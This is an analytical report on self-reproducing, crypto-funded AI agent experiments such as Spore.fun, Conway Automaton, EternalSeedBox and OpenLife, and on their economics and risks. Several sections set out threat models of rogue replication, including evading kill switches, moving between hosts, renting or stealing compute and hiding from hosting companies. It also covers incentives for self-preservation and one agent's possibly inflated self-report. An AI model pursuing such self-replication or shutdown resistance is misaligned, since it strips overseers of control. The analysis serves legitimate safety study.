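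On-chain trading had almost stopped by March 2026. Bitquery's *SPORE Token on Solana* listed seven trades worth $186 over about nine hours on 22 March. Two trades were listed twice, under both the service that routed them and the pool that carried them out, so there were only five trades, worth about $148. The only purchase was for $5.74.

By late November, a day's trading came to less than ten cents. Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price* listed a daily trading volume of $0.0018 on 29 November, a valuation of $59,917, and 18,669 holders, up from about 10,000 in December 2024. The increase is not evidence of continued interest, because holding a token costs nothing and many people may have decided that their tokens, worth about $3 per holder on average, weren't worth the trouble of selling.

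The founder would have had little money by then, even if its program was still running. If it had kept its tenth of the token supply, that stake would have been worth about $6,000 at the latest price. Selling it all would have brought in considerably less, because the pools held only $15,719 in tokens and other currencies combined.

### Whether the offspring did better than other tokens

The offspring did much better than ordinary tokens at attracting buyers quickly. Between three and seven of the 13 (23% to 54%) reproduced. Under the rules, each of those parents had to reach a valuation of $500,000, whereas fewer than 2% of Pump.fun tokens reached even the much lower valuation at which they left the bonding curve. This comparison depends on whether the developers enforced the threshold, and Hu and Rong don't list the parents' valuations.

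Other AI tokens also did well in those weeks. AGIXT, the token of a software developer's agent project, launched on Pump.fun on 16 January 2025. Squiffs reports that its valuation rose from $75,000 to $100 million within five hours, then fell to $61 million. The peak was 200 times the $500,000 valuation at which a Spore.fun agent could reproduce. AGIXT was exceptionally successful, but it shows that a token associated with AI could pass $500,000 during that period without belonging to a family of self-reproducing agents.

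AI tokens from the same boom would be a fairer comparison for survival. Deka's *82 AI Projects Launched, But Only 27 Survive* reports a count by Nansen, a blockchain analytics company, which found that 27 of the 82 projects with tokens from the Solana AI Hackathon, or about 33%, were still valued above $1 million. Some of the leading tokens had fallen at least 70% from their highs.

SPORE was worth more than $1 million in May 2025, but not in July. Spore.fun's 14 tokens would have matched the hackathon's rate in May only if at least four of the offspring's tokens were also worth more than $1 million. This seems unlikely because the offspring had all died by then, although Hu and Rong don't give the tokens' prices. Deka's article is undated, and the two groups may have had different amounts of time to fail.

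The hackathon projects also had people who could keep improving a product. The Hive, which Deka names among the biggest winners, offered AI-assisted trading tools, so it could attract users who didn't want to speculate on its token. Spore.fun's offspring had to hold buyers' attention with posts and the prospect of more offspring, and that prospect disappeared when the births stopped.

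## Reproduction paid for from a cash balance

Spore.fun's agents qualified to reproduce based on the price of a token, though they could rarely have sold it at that price. In two systems from 2026, Conway Automaton and EternalSeedBox, a parent instead pays for its child from a balance it can spend. A third system, OpenLife, put agents under similar pressure to cover their own costs, but none is known to have reproduced.

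Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe the general rule. An agent collects revenue in its own wallet, pays its bills, and reproduces once its capital exceeds a "replication budget". It is self-funding if its expected revenue over a given period, E[R], at least covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transactions) + C(retries).

The last term is the cost of failed attempts that the agent has to repeat.

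Meeting this condition keeps an agent running, but reproduction requires a surplus. If a child costs B and the agent earns s more than it spends each day, it can afford a child every B/s days. An agent that only breaks even can never save enough for one, so a lineage of such agents would shrink whenever an accident shut one down.

### What a cash threshold changes

Bitcoin and dollars are much easier to spend than a memecoin. A Spore.fun agent that sold all its tokens would have driven their price down, but an agent with $50,000 in bitcoin could sell all of it without noticeably moving bitcoin's price. That price can still fall, which would shorten the time that all agents holding bitcoin could afford to keep running. Agents that hold stablecoins, which are tokens designed to stay at one dollar, largely avoid this.

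A cash threshold is also harder to fake than a valuation threshold. A trader who briefly pushes up a token's valuation can get most of the money back, but an outsider who wants to trigger reproduction under a cash rule has to give the agent the money for good, which pays for the child.

But a cash balance doesn't show that an agent earned the money, which may have come from its maker. One of the EternalSeedBox experiments showed that a founding agent with a large enough endowment can have dozens of descendants without earning anything. To tell whether a lineage supports itself, an observer needs to know the source of the money as well as the amount.

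Qu and colleagues outline three ways to divide money between offspring and the original developer. Each offspring can keep its own wallet and all its revenue, all of them can share one wallet, or each can pay part of its surplus into a wallet shared with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements with a shared wallet to appear first, because developers profit directly from them. Conway Automaton and EternalSeedBox gave offspring separate wallets, although Conway's makers can still profit by renting servers to the agents.

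### Conway Automaton

CryptoRank reports that the developer Sigil Wen announced on X on 17 February 2026 that he had created the first AI able to pay its own costs, improve itself and reproduce without human involvement. Spore.fun had made much the same claim 14 months earlier. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, warned that giving AI more autonomy without strong human alignment could increase systemic risk.

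The software is open source, and Conway Research's *Automaton* page describes how it works. An automaton is a language-model agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and a rented Linux machine. It starts from a "genesis prompt" written by its creator, and then repeatedly reviews its situation, chooses an action and observes the result. Each step costs money, which comes out of a credit balance. The balance puts the automaton in one of four survival tiers:

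| Tier | What the automaton does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading language model and runs its scheduled checks often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

The tiers let an automaton run longer on its remaining balance, but they could also keep it short of money. An agent low on funds switches to a weaker model just when it most needs to find paying work. The switch helps only if it saves more than the agent loses in earnings.

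To reproduce, an automaton rents a new machine, puts money in the child's wallet and writes the child's genesis prompt. The child must then cover its own costs. Parent and child can exchange messages, and the software records the lineage.

In its description, Conway Research says only that a "successful" automaton replicates. It gives no required balance, so any numerical threshold would have to be in the code. If the code has none, the language model would in effect determine when an automaton can afford a child, and the result could differ between two automatons with the same balance.

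An automaton's offspring could vary far more than Spore.fun's. The parent can write any prompt for its child, and automatons can edit their own source code while running. The only fixed part is a short "constitution", which every child receives unchanged. It forbids harm and deception, and requires the agent to accept death rather than break the rule against harm. But a freely written prompt doesn't guarantee heredity. A parent that runs a translation service might tell its child to trade cryptocurrency, and the two would then have little in common besides their software. Conway Research doesn't specify whether a child also gets its parent's edits to the code.

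The constitution calls honest work the only legitimate path to survival, but the software includes a command that lets the creator add money to an automaton's balance. An automaton that has run for months may therefore have survived on payments from customers or on money from its creator.

### One agent and its 371 workers

The most detailed first-person account of life as an automaton is *Surviving as an AI Agent*, posted by Tiphis on the programmers' site Dev.to. The narrator is "Fortune Cat", an agent on Conway's servers, and a note at the end credits the agent with writing and publishing the post. The agent had been running for over 230 hours and had about $7.61 in credits left. According to a section headed "Lessons from 371 Child Agents", all 371 were dead.

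The heading is misleading because the text under it describes short-lived workers. The agent gave each one a task of at most four hours, and they often failed because of network faults, timeouts or too little money. The post mentions no attempt by any of them to support itself by earning money. Counting them as offspring would give Fortune Cat a reproduction number of 371, even though none of them survived.

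Nobody has independently verified the account. The post lists "revenue models that actually work", including tips for articles, paid tools and research services, but doesn't give the income from any of them or the starting balance. An agent could have $7.61 left after ten days whether it had earned nothing or had earned and spent $100. The post ends with a wallet address and a request for tips, and a dramatic story about an agent close to death would have suited an attempt to raise money.

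Some of its details are still plausible and useful. Tiphis reports entering the low-compute tier at under $1 and sending distress signals at under 10 cents, and estimates that smaller models cut the cost of inference by about 90%. If these figures are right, the agent was operating with only a few dollars, so the price of one server mattered a great deal.

### How many automatons survive

No independent count of surviving automatons appears to exist. Each automaton registers on the Base blockchain under ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents, but a count of registrations would overstate the number still running. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004 registries up to 13 May 2026 and found that only 15% of registrations on Base had a valid description file and at least one service that responded. The sample covered agents of every kind, so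 the survival rate for automatons could be higher or lower.

Customer reviews in the same registries are also weak evidence that the agents do useful work. Xiong and colleagues found that 90.6% of reviewers on Base showed signs of being coordinated fake identities. After they removed the suspect reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents had no valid ratings left.

In May 2026, SourcePulse's *automaton* page showed 4,524 stars for the code, which had last changed a month earlier. This popularity doesn't measure survival either, because a star is a bookmark that anyone can give without running the program.

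A better count would start from payments. A researcher could list the wallets that buy computing from Conway, find which of them got their first money from another automaton's wallet, and check how long each kept paying. Payments from a human creator's wallet would have to be counted separately. The list would show how many agents were spawned, how many shut down, and what share funded themselves.

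### EternalSeedBox and its reserve rule

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents EternalSeedBox, a fleet of rented servers that distribute freely licensed videos over BitTorrent, a system for sharing files between users. Each server, or node, has a bitcoin wallet and follows the same fixed program, with no language model. EternalSeedBox is much easier to study than Spore.fun because its rule for reproducing is exact and only one inherited number changes from parent to child.

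Every 12 hours, a node compares its money with its bills. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its bitcoin to the richest node it has on record and waits for its lease to end. If it has less than 30 days of prepaid rent, it buys more. It then checks whether it can afford a child node.

For this check, the node converts everything it owns into days of rent and subtracts the full cost of the birth. It reproduces only if the remaining runway is at least

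60 × (1 + c) days,

where c is the node's caution, the number that varies. The limit therefore applies to what the parent has left afterwards, and a node can't bankrupt itself by having a child. It must also have enough bitcoin in its wallet to pay for the child's server.

The parent pays for the child's first 30 days and gives it 40% of the bitcoin that remains. Dogariu and Pouwelse work out the effect on a parent that starts with R days of runway, including 30 days already paid on its own server. It ends up with

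R − 30 − 0.4 × (R − 60) = 0.6R − 6 days.

At the standard caution of 0.5, the parent must keep 90 days, so it needs 160 days before it can reproduce. The same formula, with the simulated rent of €98 a month, gives the requirements for other caution values.

| Caution | Runway the parent must keep | Runway needed before a birth | Value at €3.27 a day | Child's starting runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
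| 0.35 (minimum) | 81 days | 145 days | €474 | 64 days |
| 0.5 (standard) | 90 days | 160 days | €523 | 70 days |
| 0.9 (maximum) | 114 days | 200 days | €653 | 86 days |

A node with income slightly above its rent would reproduce very slowly. After reproducing at standard caution, it has to save another 70 days' rent before it can do so again. That would take 70 days if it earned twice its rent, but 700 days if it earned 10% more than its rent. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that the fleet can sustain and grow itself when income covers the rent, but this is true only if income exceeds the rent by enough to replace the nodes that fail.

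A child inherits its parent's caution, shifted one-fifth of the way back towards 0.5 and changed by a small random amount, typically about 0.05. In the Price equation, the shift towards 0.5 is part of the transmission term, and it counteracts selection for very high or very low caution.

### Thirty-three nodes on €10,000

Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the node software on private copies of the Bitcoin payment network and the server rental market it depends on. The bitcoin had no real value, and the servers were small virtual machines on one computer, where a simulated day passed in about 22 seconds. The nodes ran essentially the same program they would run in a real deployment, so the tests are good evidence that the payments and births work. The tests can't show whether anybody would pay for the service.

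In the first experiment, the founder received the equivalent of €10,000 and the fleet had no income. It grew to 33 nodes, with every birth in the first 25 days. The first node died on day 49 and the last on day 153.

Reproduction in this experiment only divided the original money. At €3.27 a day, €10,000 pays for 3,061 days of server time, whether one node uses it for over eight years or 33 nodes use it for about three months each. Applying the rule repeatedly to 3,061 days at a constant caution of 0.5 gives 28 nodes, close to the actual 33. Mutations that lowered caution could explain some of the extra births.

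An observer who counted only births would have seen rapid population growth in those 25 days, even though the fleet had no customers and was certain to die out. Any early burst of reproduction among agents with a generous founder could look the same.

Sixteen of the 33 nodes lived for 88 to 92 days, a second group lived for 57 to 65, and a few lived for about 30, 118 or 151. Dogariu and Pouwelse attribute the main group to the 90-day reserve and the shorter-lived ones to late children that inherited little. But by their formula, a parent at standard caution that can only just afford a child gives it 70 days of funding, and a parent that has reproduced for the last time can have 90 to 160 days of funding left.

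The lifespans fall close to multiples of 30 days, the length of a lease renewal, which suggests another explanation. If nodes can't buy part of a renewal, a node with enough money for 70 days would run for about 60 and send the rest to a richer node when it shut down. That would explain most of the pattern, but not the few nodes that ran for only 30 days.

### Why caution did not pay

The second experiment gave the nodes a simulated income to test whether caution would evolve. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected cautious nodes to survive hard times better and less cautious ones to reproduce faster in good times.

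The computer could run only about 60 to 80 nodes, so income stopped whenever the fleet reached 60 and started again when it fell to 40. While income was on, the total was set at up to ten times the fleet's rent because the overloaded test network lost about half of the payments. Nodes received at most about five times their rent on average, and their shares varied randomly from node to node and from day to day.

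Over 510 days, the fleet had 268 births and 190 deaths, and it mostly stayed between 40 and 80 nodes. About 160 nodes lived less than 80 days. A few that received a lot of money early lived far longer and kept reproducing, some for over 500 days. The experiment ended when the computer crashed.

To test the effect of caution, Dogariu and Pouwelse left out the first 200 days, when the nodes were still too similar, and split the rest at the median.

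| Measure | Low caution | High caution |
|---|---|---|
| Births per node per day, with income | 0.0294 | 0.0198 |
| Deaths per node per day, without income | 0.0066 | 0.0088 |

Less cautious nodes had about 50% more births when money was coming in, and cautious nodes had no survival advantage when the income stopped. On these figures, selection favoured low caution.

Less cautious nodes had more births, as the rule predicts, but the gap is surprisingly large. A node with a caution of 0.4 needs to save 66 days' rent for each additional child, and one with 0.6 needs 74, so with equal incomes the less cautious node should have only about 12% more births. The rest of the gap may have come from chance. A few rich nodes produced many of the children, and if most of those nodes happened to have low caution, their luck with the random income would look like an advantage of the trait. Repeating the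 experiment with different random payments would show how much of the gap remains.

Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that caution didn't improve survival because the pauses in income were short compared with the periods of plenty. But by their own rates, the pauses would have been longer. If roughly 0.8% of nodes die each day, a fleet of 70 would take about 70 days to shrink to 40. With income, it would grow back to 60 in three or four weeks.

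A likelier reason is that caution did not affect most of the deaths. It determines how much money a parent keeps after a birth, so it can't protect the short-lived nodes that never have enough to reproduce, which made up most of the fleet. Among parents, the difference was small. A caution of 0.4 leaves a reserve of at least 84 days and 0.6 leaves at least 96, both enough to outlast a 70-day pause. Higher caution would help most if pauses regularly outlasted the smaller reserve but not the larger one.

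The evidence for the apparent disadvantage of cautious nodes is also weak. Even if the comparison had included all 190 deaths, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty. It included fewer because it left out the first 200 days and every period with income.

Nor did low caution take over the fleet. By day 450, the most cautious of three groups made up 43% of living nodes and the least cautious 40%, while the middle group had fallen from 43% at day 90 to 16%. Dogariu and Pouwelse consider whether the alternating income rewarded both extremes. Some of this spread needs no selection, since mutations accumulate. If every node were equally successful, repeated mutation with the pull towards 0.5 would eventually give caution a typical spread of

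0.05 / √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.083,

and the middle group would shrink to about a third of the fleet. The further fall to 16% could reflect selection, but at that point the middle group had only about six to thirteen nodes, many of them probably close relatives.

EternalSeedBox therefore has inherited variation, which Spore.fun's published record lacks, and a clear link between the trait and reproduction. But the strength and causes of selection remain uncertain because there was one run, with a few dozen nodes alive at a time.

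### The missing income

A real EternalSeedBox node would have to earn €3.27 a day from people who watch or store videos. Dogariu and Pouwelse estimate that the fleet's storage costs €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the €20 to €25 that commercial providers charge for storage alone. They expect customers to pay the difference only for material that other services might remove. They leave designing a payment system to future work, so the fleet has no tested source of revenue.

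Agents that use language models can at least look for different kinds of work, but there is little evidence that they can earn enough from it to cover their costs. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which leading agents completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. That result dates from 2025 and probably understates what current agents can do. Qu and colleagues also cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Whether it made a profit depends on its running costs, which would be $168 a week at a dollar an hour, a price they mention for one inexpensive model.

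Some commercial platforms now run agents under the same pressure. On build or die, each agent has its own server and wallet and runs until its deposit is gone. *The Graveyard*, the platform's list of dead agents, includes a short epitaph for each and had 66 entries in May 2026. Of the 20 on its first page, six had exhausted their budgets, users had shut down five, and the other nine had no stated cause. According to its epitaph, one agent had run for 950 cycles without a customer. Another had answered five requests, all of them free. The list leaves out successful agents, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but it illustrates how an agent can stay busy for hundreds of cycles without finding a paying customer.

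*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to make language-model agents earn enough to cover their own running costs. It follows six agents over about twelve weeks from late March 2026. Several members of the team had previously built the LIFE contract, which ran only on a test network. OpenLife's agents faced real costs and potential customers, but the paper reports no reproduction.

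The agents began with a fixed balance of $600 and were supposed to run until it was gone. They wrote essays, composed music, built websites and posted on X. Early on, a program woke them every five minutes, and the first agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. Mass posting got little response, and several ways of making money turned out to be unavailable to them.

In late April, the team removed an instruction in the underlying software that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. The team also described the agents in their prompts as artificial life. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but the team made other changes in the same period and can't separate the effects. Still, no agent earned enough to support itself before the $600 ran out, so from 9 May the team paid a basic income of $15 a day.

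The first sale came on day 85, in mid-June. One agent, sami, had collected its essays into a short book and listed it on a payment platform, where a stranger bought it for $5. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any assigned task. The $5 equaled eight hours of the basic income and less than 1% of the more than $500 the team had paid out in basic income by then.

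People also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. These figures don't include that labour, and an agent that had to pay for it would have needed a much higher income.

Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on the agents and partly on the internet, where sign-up checks are designed for human users. They observe that a language model that is good at solving assigned problems is much worse at finding problems to solve that would help it survive. The agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger models released since then might do better.

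Reproduction would have required far more than breaking even. If an OpenLife agent that cost $15 a day had followed EternalSeedBox's rule at standard caution, it would have needed $2,400 in savings before its first child. That equals 480 sales of sami's book, beyond those that covered its running costs.

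## What the agents still depended on, and what this implies for replication in the wild

Even a well-funded Spore.fun agent would have needed other people's services. The agents rented servers, posted on X, issued tokens through Pump.fun and used a language model they didn't own. Hu and Rong call the resulting opportunities to shut an agent down "stacked veto points", and they name the developers' kill switch, social-media platforms, domain-name registrars and the venues where tokens trade. The other entries in the table below follow from how the agents worked.

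| Party | How it could stop a lineage | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun's developers | Use the kill switch, or stop maintaining the launch procedure | Spend an agent's money |
| X | Suspend the agents' accounts or restrict automated posting | Stop the programs or freeze the wallets |
| Phala, as computing provider | Switch off the servers or refuse to rent them | Read the wallet keys |
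| Supplier of the language model | Cut off access | Recall a model that others had already downloaded |
| Pump.fun and Raydium | Refuse new tokens or hide existing ones on their sites | Erase tokens from Solana's ledger |
| Buyers | Stop buying, or sell | Stop an agent that had other money |

The developers had the most control. Hu and Rong describe the kill switch as the way a failed agent's program ended, but they don't report whether anyone used it manually on any of the 13 offspring.

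Several of these parties were the same company. Phala's team built Spore.fun and rented out the servers, and according to Hu and Rong, the language model ran on Phala's servers too. They don't name the model. If Phala's servers only passed requests to an outside supplier, that supplier could have cut off every agent at once.

Having more offspring gave a lineage little protection against this. Suppose each of the six parties had a 10% chance of cutting off the whole lineage in a given year, independently of the others. The lineage's chance of surviving the year would be 0.9⁶, or 53%, whether it had two agents or 200. Offspring add security only if they depend on different suppliers. Hu and Rong argue that agents can resist shutdown by moving from host to host on networks of independently owned computers, but they don't report that any Spore.fun agent moved.

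### X as a gatekeeper

X limits an account to 2,400 posts a day and sets half-hourly caps. The founder averaged about 140 posts a day, roughly 6% of the daily limit, so only a burst of replies could have brought it near a cap. X's content rules were a greater danger. They ban duplicate posts and attempts to manipulate trending topics, and an agent that promotes a token by replying to thousands of strangers could easily break them.

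Accounts that use X's developer interface must also keep a verified phone number on record, which somebody has to supply. Hu and Rong don't report whether the agents used this interface or whose number they gave.

In April 2025, X introduced an authenticity policy against "inauthentic accounts, behaviors, or content", which lets it suspend bots it considers manipulative. Most of the Spore.fun births had probably happened by then, so the policy doesn't explain very well why the lineage stopped growing. The founder went on posting until January 2026, so X either tolerated the account for about nine months or didn't notice it.

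### What a TEE does and does not protect

Phala's staff could turn off the sealed machine an agent ran on, but they couldn't take the agent's wallet key unless the hardware had an exploitable flaw. If the machine held the only copy of the key, nobody could have spent the agent's money after a shutdown.

A TEE can also prove which code it is running, but that code may still contain a kill switch or accept instructions from its developers. An outsider has to read the source code to find out.

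A TEE also doesn't protect anything stored elsewhere. An agent can lose its X account even if nobody else knows the password. Agents also receive messages from outside the TEE, which trolls used to poison their memories. A developer could have steered an agent the same way, by sending it suggestions. The TEE would have made this harder to detect, because outsiders can't inspect what reaches the program inside.

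Once a Spore.fun agent's server was gone, a payment to its wallet would not have restarted it unless somebody had kept its key, settings and memory. Some accounts overstate how hard such agents are to stop. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design piece built around a fictional technical standard from 2035, claims that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but never dies, and that anyone can revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. That could be true of an agent like the LIFE contract, whose whole program is on the ledger.

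Hu and Fangting argue more convincingly that if nobody could switch an agent off, control would move to websites that could delist it, services that could refuse to deal with it, and stablecoin issuers that could freeze its money. For agents that reproduce from a cash balance, holding stablecoins avoids price swings but lets a company block their funds.

### Checking for hidden human help

Agents can also depend on hidden help from people, who might write an agent's best posts, buy its token through an anonymous wallet or pay its server bill. Spore.fun's developers are known to have rewritten the launch procedure twice, but nobody has published a full list of the help its agents received. OpenLife's team did disclose the help its agents received.

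On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents appeared to claim consciousness, found a religion and declare humanity obsolete, and screenshots spread around the world. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

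Li looked for human involvement in the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes each agent on a regular schedule, in this case every four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap:

CoV = σ / μ.

An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to measure, 26.5% were below 0.5 and 36.8% were above 1.

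Li then identified the first agent to post about each of six viral themes. None was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was in the middle group, and two had posted too rarely to classify.

Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven, but six cases are too few to support so strong a claim. Only four agents could be classified, and four drawn at random from all those measured would have had a 29% chance of including none from the autonomous group. The method does have some independent support, because irregular posters were more likely to belong to X accounts with no followers (28.5%, compared with 18.3% for the most regular posters).

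Another of Li's checks may be misleading. A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and people then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that the measure detects human control. But the outage would make a regular agent look irregular, since nine gaps of four hours between posts and one of 44 hours give a CoV of 1.5. Unless Li left that gap out of the calculation, it could explain much of the difference.

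Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either, because a person can schedule prompts or write a script. Li acknowledges the first problem and also admits that the study had no posts of known origin to test the method on.

Hu and Rong report no test of this kind for Spore.fun, and nobody else appears to have published one. They had suitable data, because the founder's 946 original posts over four months averaged about one every three hours. The replies would be less useful, since their timing depends on when other people post. An analyst would also need to know how the software scheduled posts, because a program can post at random intervals.

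The developers could have tested autonomy more directly by announcing a period in which they would leave the agents alone and publishing everything the agents received during it. Someone would also need to check payments into the server accounts. An agent that kept posting, paying its bills and reproducing for three months under those conditions would be much better evidence of autonomy than any pattern in its timing.

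### Who bore the cost

Token buyers supplied the money and took most of the financial risk. Nobody has published a figure for their losses. Hu and Rong write that some traders made significant gains and infer that others may have lost money.

SPORE's valuation fell by about $80 million between its peak and May 2025, but that doesn't show how much buyers lost, because most holders hadn't paid the peak price. Someone who spent $1,000 at the peak had tokens worth about $14 by May 2025, while the seller kept the $1,000. Traders as a group lost only what went to fees and to the agents, plus whatever money remained in the trading pools. Ordinary buyers lost more than that if snipers came out ahead. Solana's ledger records what each wallet paid and received, so a researcher could calculate the losses and see who gained.

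Tong had warned readers about the risk, but Hu and Rong ask whether buyers understood the added risk of dealing with an autonomous agent. The developers' changes to the launch procedure were also a risk.

### Who answers for an offspring

If one of Adam's children had defrauded its buyers, it is unclear who would have been responsible. Hu and Rong ask whether responsibility should fall on the original developers, the agent itself or the people who chose to trade with it. They leave the question open, but consider blaming the agent legally and practically problematic.

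Qu and colleagues explain that the law doesn't recognise software as a legal actor, so plaintiffs have to sue the people and companies behind it. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues expect such cases to become harder as agents adapt and reproduce, because the harmful behaviour may have little to do with what the original developer wrote.

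As a remedy, they propose a limited legal status, similar to a company's, under which a court could fine an agent or require it to carry insurance. They warn that developers might use this status to escape liability, so courts would also need the power to seize an agent's funds and to hold responsible those who materially enable or profit from it.

Seizing an agent's funds would have achieved little at Spore.fun. A court couldn't have extracted the agent's key from a sealed machine, and the agent's holdings were probably mostly its own token, whose price would have collapsed in a forced sale. Insurance or a cash deposit, paid before launch, would have protected buyers better.

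Spore.fun's makers wrote the reproduction routine, hosted the child agents, kept a kill switch and changed the launch rules when things went wrong. Hu and Fangting are therefore too pessimistic here when they argue that responsibility for self-spawning agents spreads across model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop them. There is a good practical case for holding the makers responsible for a grandchild agent as well as for the founding one, although the sources mention no court ruling on this.

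The case would be less clear for Conway Automaton, whose code anyone can download and run. *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a position paper from the AI safety group COAI Research, points out that an automaton's creator has the right to audit it but no duty to intervene. The group proposes a public register of new agents and their parents, and an independent check of each new agent before it starts work. A register would help only with agents whose operators chose to comply or could be identified.

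### The case for treating Spore.fun as a warning

Qu and colleagues argue that agents able to sustain themselves without human involvement are a near-term possibility, because the necessary parts already exist. Programs can hold money, rent servers and install copies of themselves. A lineage becomes hard to remove, in their account, once it creates working copies faster than others can take them down:

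λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).

If 100 agents produce ten children a month and lose eight to shutdowns, the population grows. For agents that must fund themselves, the losses also include those that run out of money. Comparing births with losses works best when agents fail one at a time. At Spore.fun, Phala could have shut down the whole lineage in a day, however fast it had been growing.

Spore.fun supports part of the argument. Its wallets, sealed machines and birth routine worked together well enough to produce 13 offspring, and thousands of people bought tokens in the first week. Developers also had reasons to build it. Qu and colleagues mention profit, but also compare such projects to Bitcoin, which began as an open-ended experiment.

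Qu and colleagues answer several objections to the possibility of self-sustaining agents. An agent needn't be good at every kind of work, because one profitable niche may be enough. Hosting companies and regulators can make such agents rarer, but a developer who is anonymous or doesn't care about legal risk may still release one. A small number could still matter, as early computer viruses and networks of hijacked computers did. These are good replies to the claim that self-sustaining agents are impossible, but they don't show that such agents are close. Qu and colleagues themselves describe Spore.fun and similar projects as economically limited, because most depend on issuing memecoins and a change in a platform's policy could break them.

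COAI Research is more concerned about motives. It argues that an agent that stops existing when it runs out of money has an incentive to protect itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, and that a short written constitution may not restrain it. An agent close to bankruptcy would have the strongest incentive to interpret its rules loosely. The argument is plausible, but Hu and Rong don't report that any Spore.fun agent resisted its kill switch or tried to escape its host, or describe an experiment that tested for this. COAI Research concedes that current automatons probably can't cause serious harm.

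### Why it was a weak test of rogue replication

The opposing view is that AI systems that copied themselves without permission would be in a very different position from these agents, whose makers wanted them to reproduce, announced it and repaired the process when it failed. The agents' growth also depended on speculation and ended within five months.

| | Spore.fun's agents | A rogue population |
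|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Sought as much attention as possible | Would try to hide |
| Computing | Rented it from the company that built them | Could steal it, or rent it under false names |
| Funding | Had to sell a public token | Would need no public token, and less money if it stole computing |
| Language model | Shared one that others supplied | Would need its own copy, or access that nobody cut off |
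| Response from people | Developers protected and repaired them | Hosting companies and security teams would try to remove it |

Some of these differences would help a rogue population. If it stole its computing power, it wouldn't need to reach the $500,000 threshold, and neither snipers nor a slump in memecoins would affect it. Spore.fun's collapse is therefore weak evidence that rogue agents would fail too.

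Other differences would make replication harder. A population in hiding couldn't advertise for buyers, and the owner of a hijacked server might notice the extra load. An agent that couldn't rely on someone else's language model, as Spore.fun parents did, would also have to copy a model's weights and find hardware able to run them. The 13 births provide very little evidence about whether an AI system could do that against opposition.

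The births also didn't demonstrate much skill by the model. It had to attract buyers, but the makers had written the birth routine in advance, so it didn't have to decide to copy itself or work out how.

### What newer models can do

Spore.fun started with a model available in late 2024, so its record is also a poor guide to what current systems could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests replication skills more directly with *RepliBench*. Black, Stickland and colleagues derived the tests by breaking autonomous replication down into the abilities it requires. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks.

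According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. Stronger models have appeared since then, so this figure, the latest available here, probably understates current skills.

The tests are simplified, and many use simulated versions of outside services. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI considered real-world success unlikely for the models it had tested. Because AISI measures the component tasks separately, a model that passes all of them may still be unable to replicate, though failing an essential task is good evidence that it can't.

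If replication took four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 75%, but it could be much lower if a failed attempt alerted someone who could prevent the next one.

Even agents that can replicate may not try to do so unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's statement that there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Spore.fun provides no evidence on this question because its agents reproduced by design.

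Its record is more relevant to replication with human help. People who want a population of agents to spread can rent the servers, pass the identity checks and supply the phone numbers, so the agents need far fewer of the skills that RepliBench measures. Qu and colleagues suggest that hosting companies watch for unusual patterns of automated server purchases, which could reveal a lineage that pays for its own servers. They also suggest that sensitive services require proof of a human user, but this would do little against agents whose supporters are willing to complete the checks for them.
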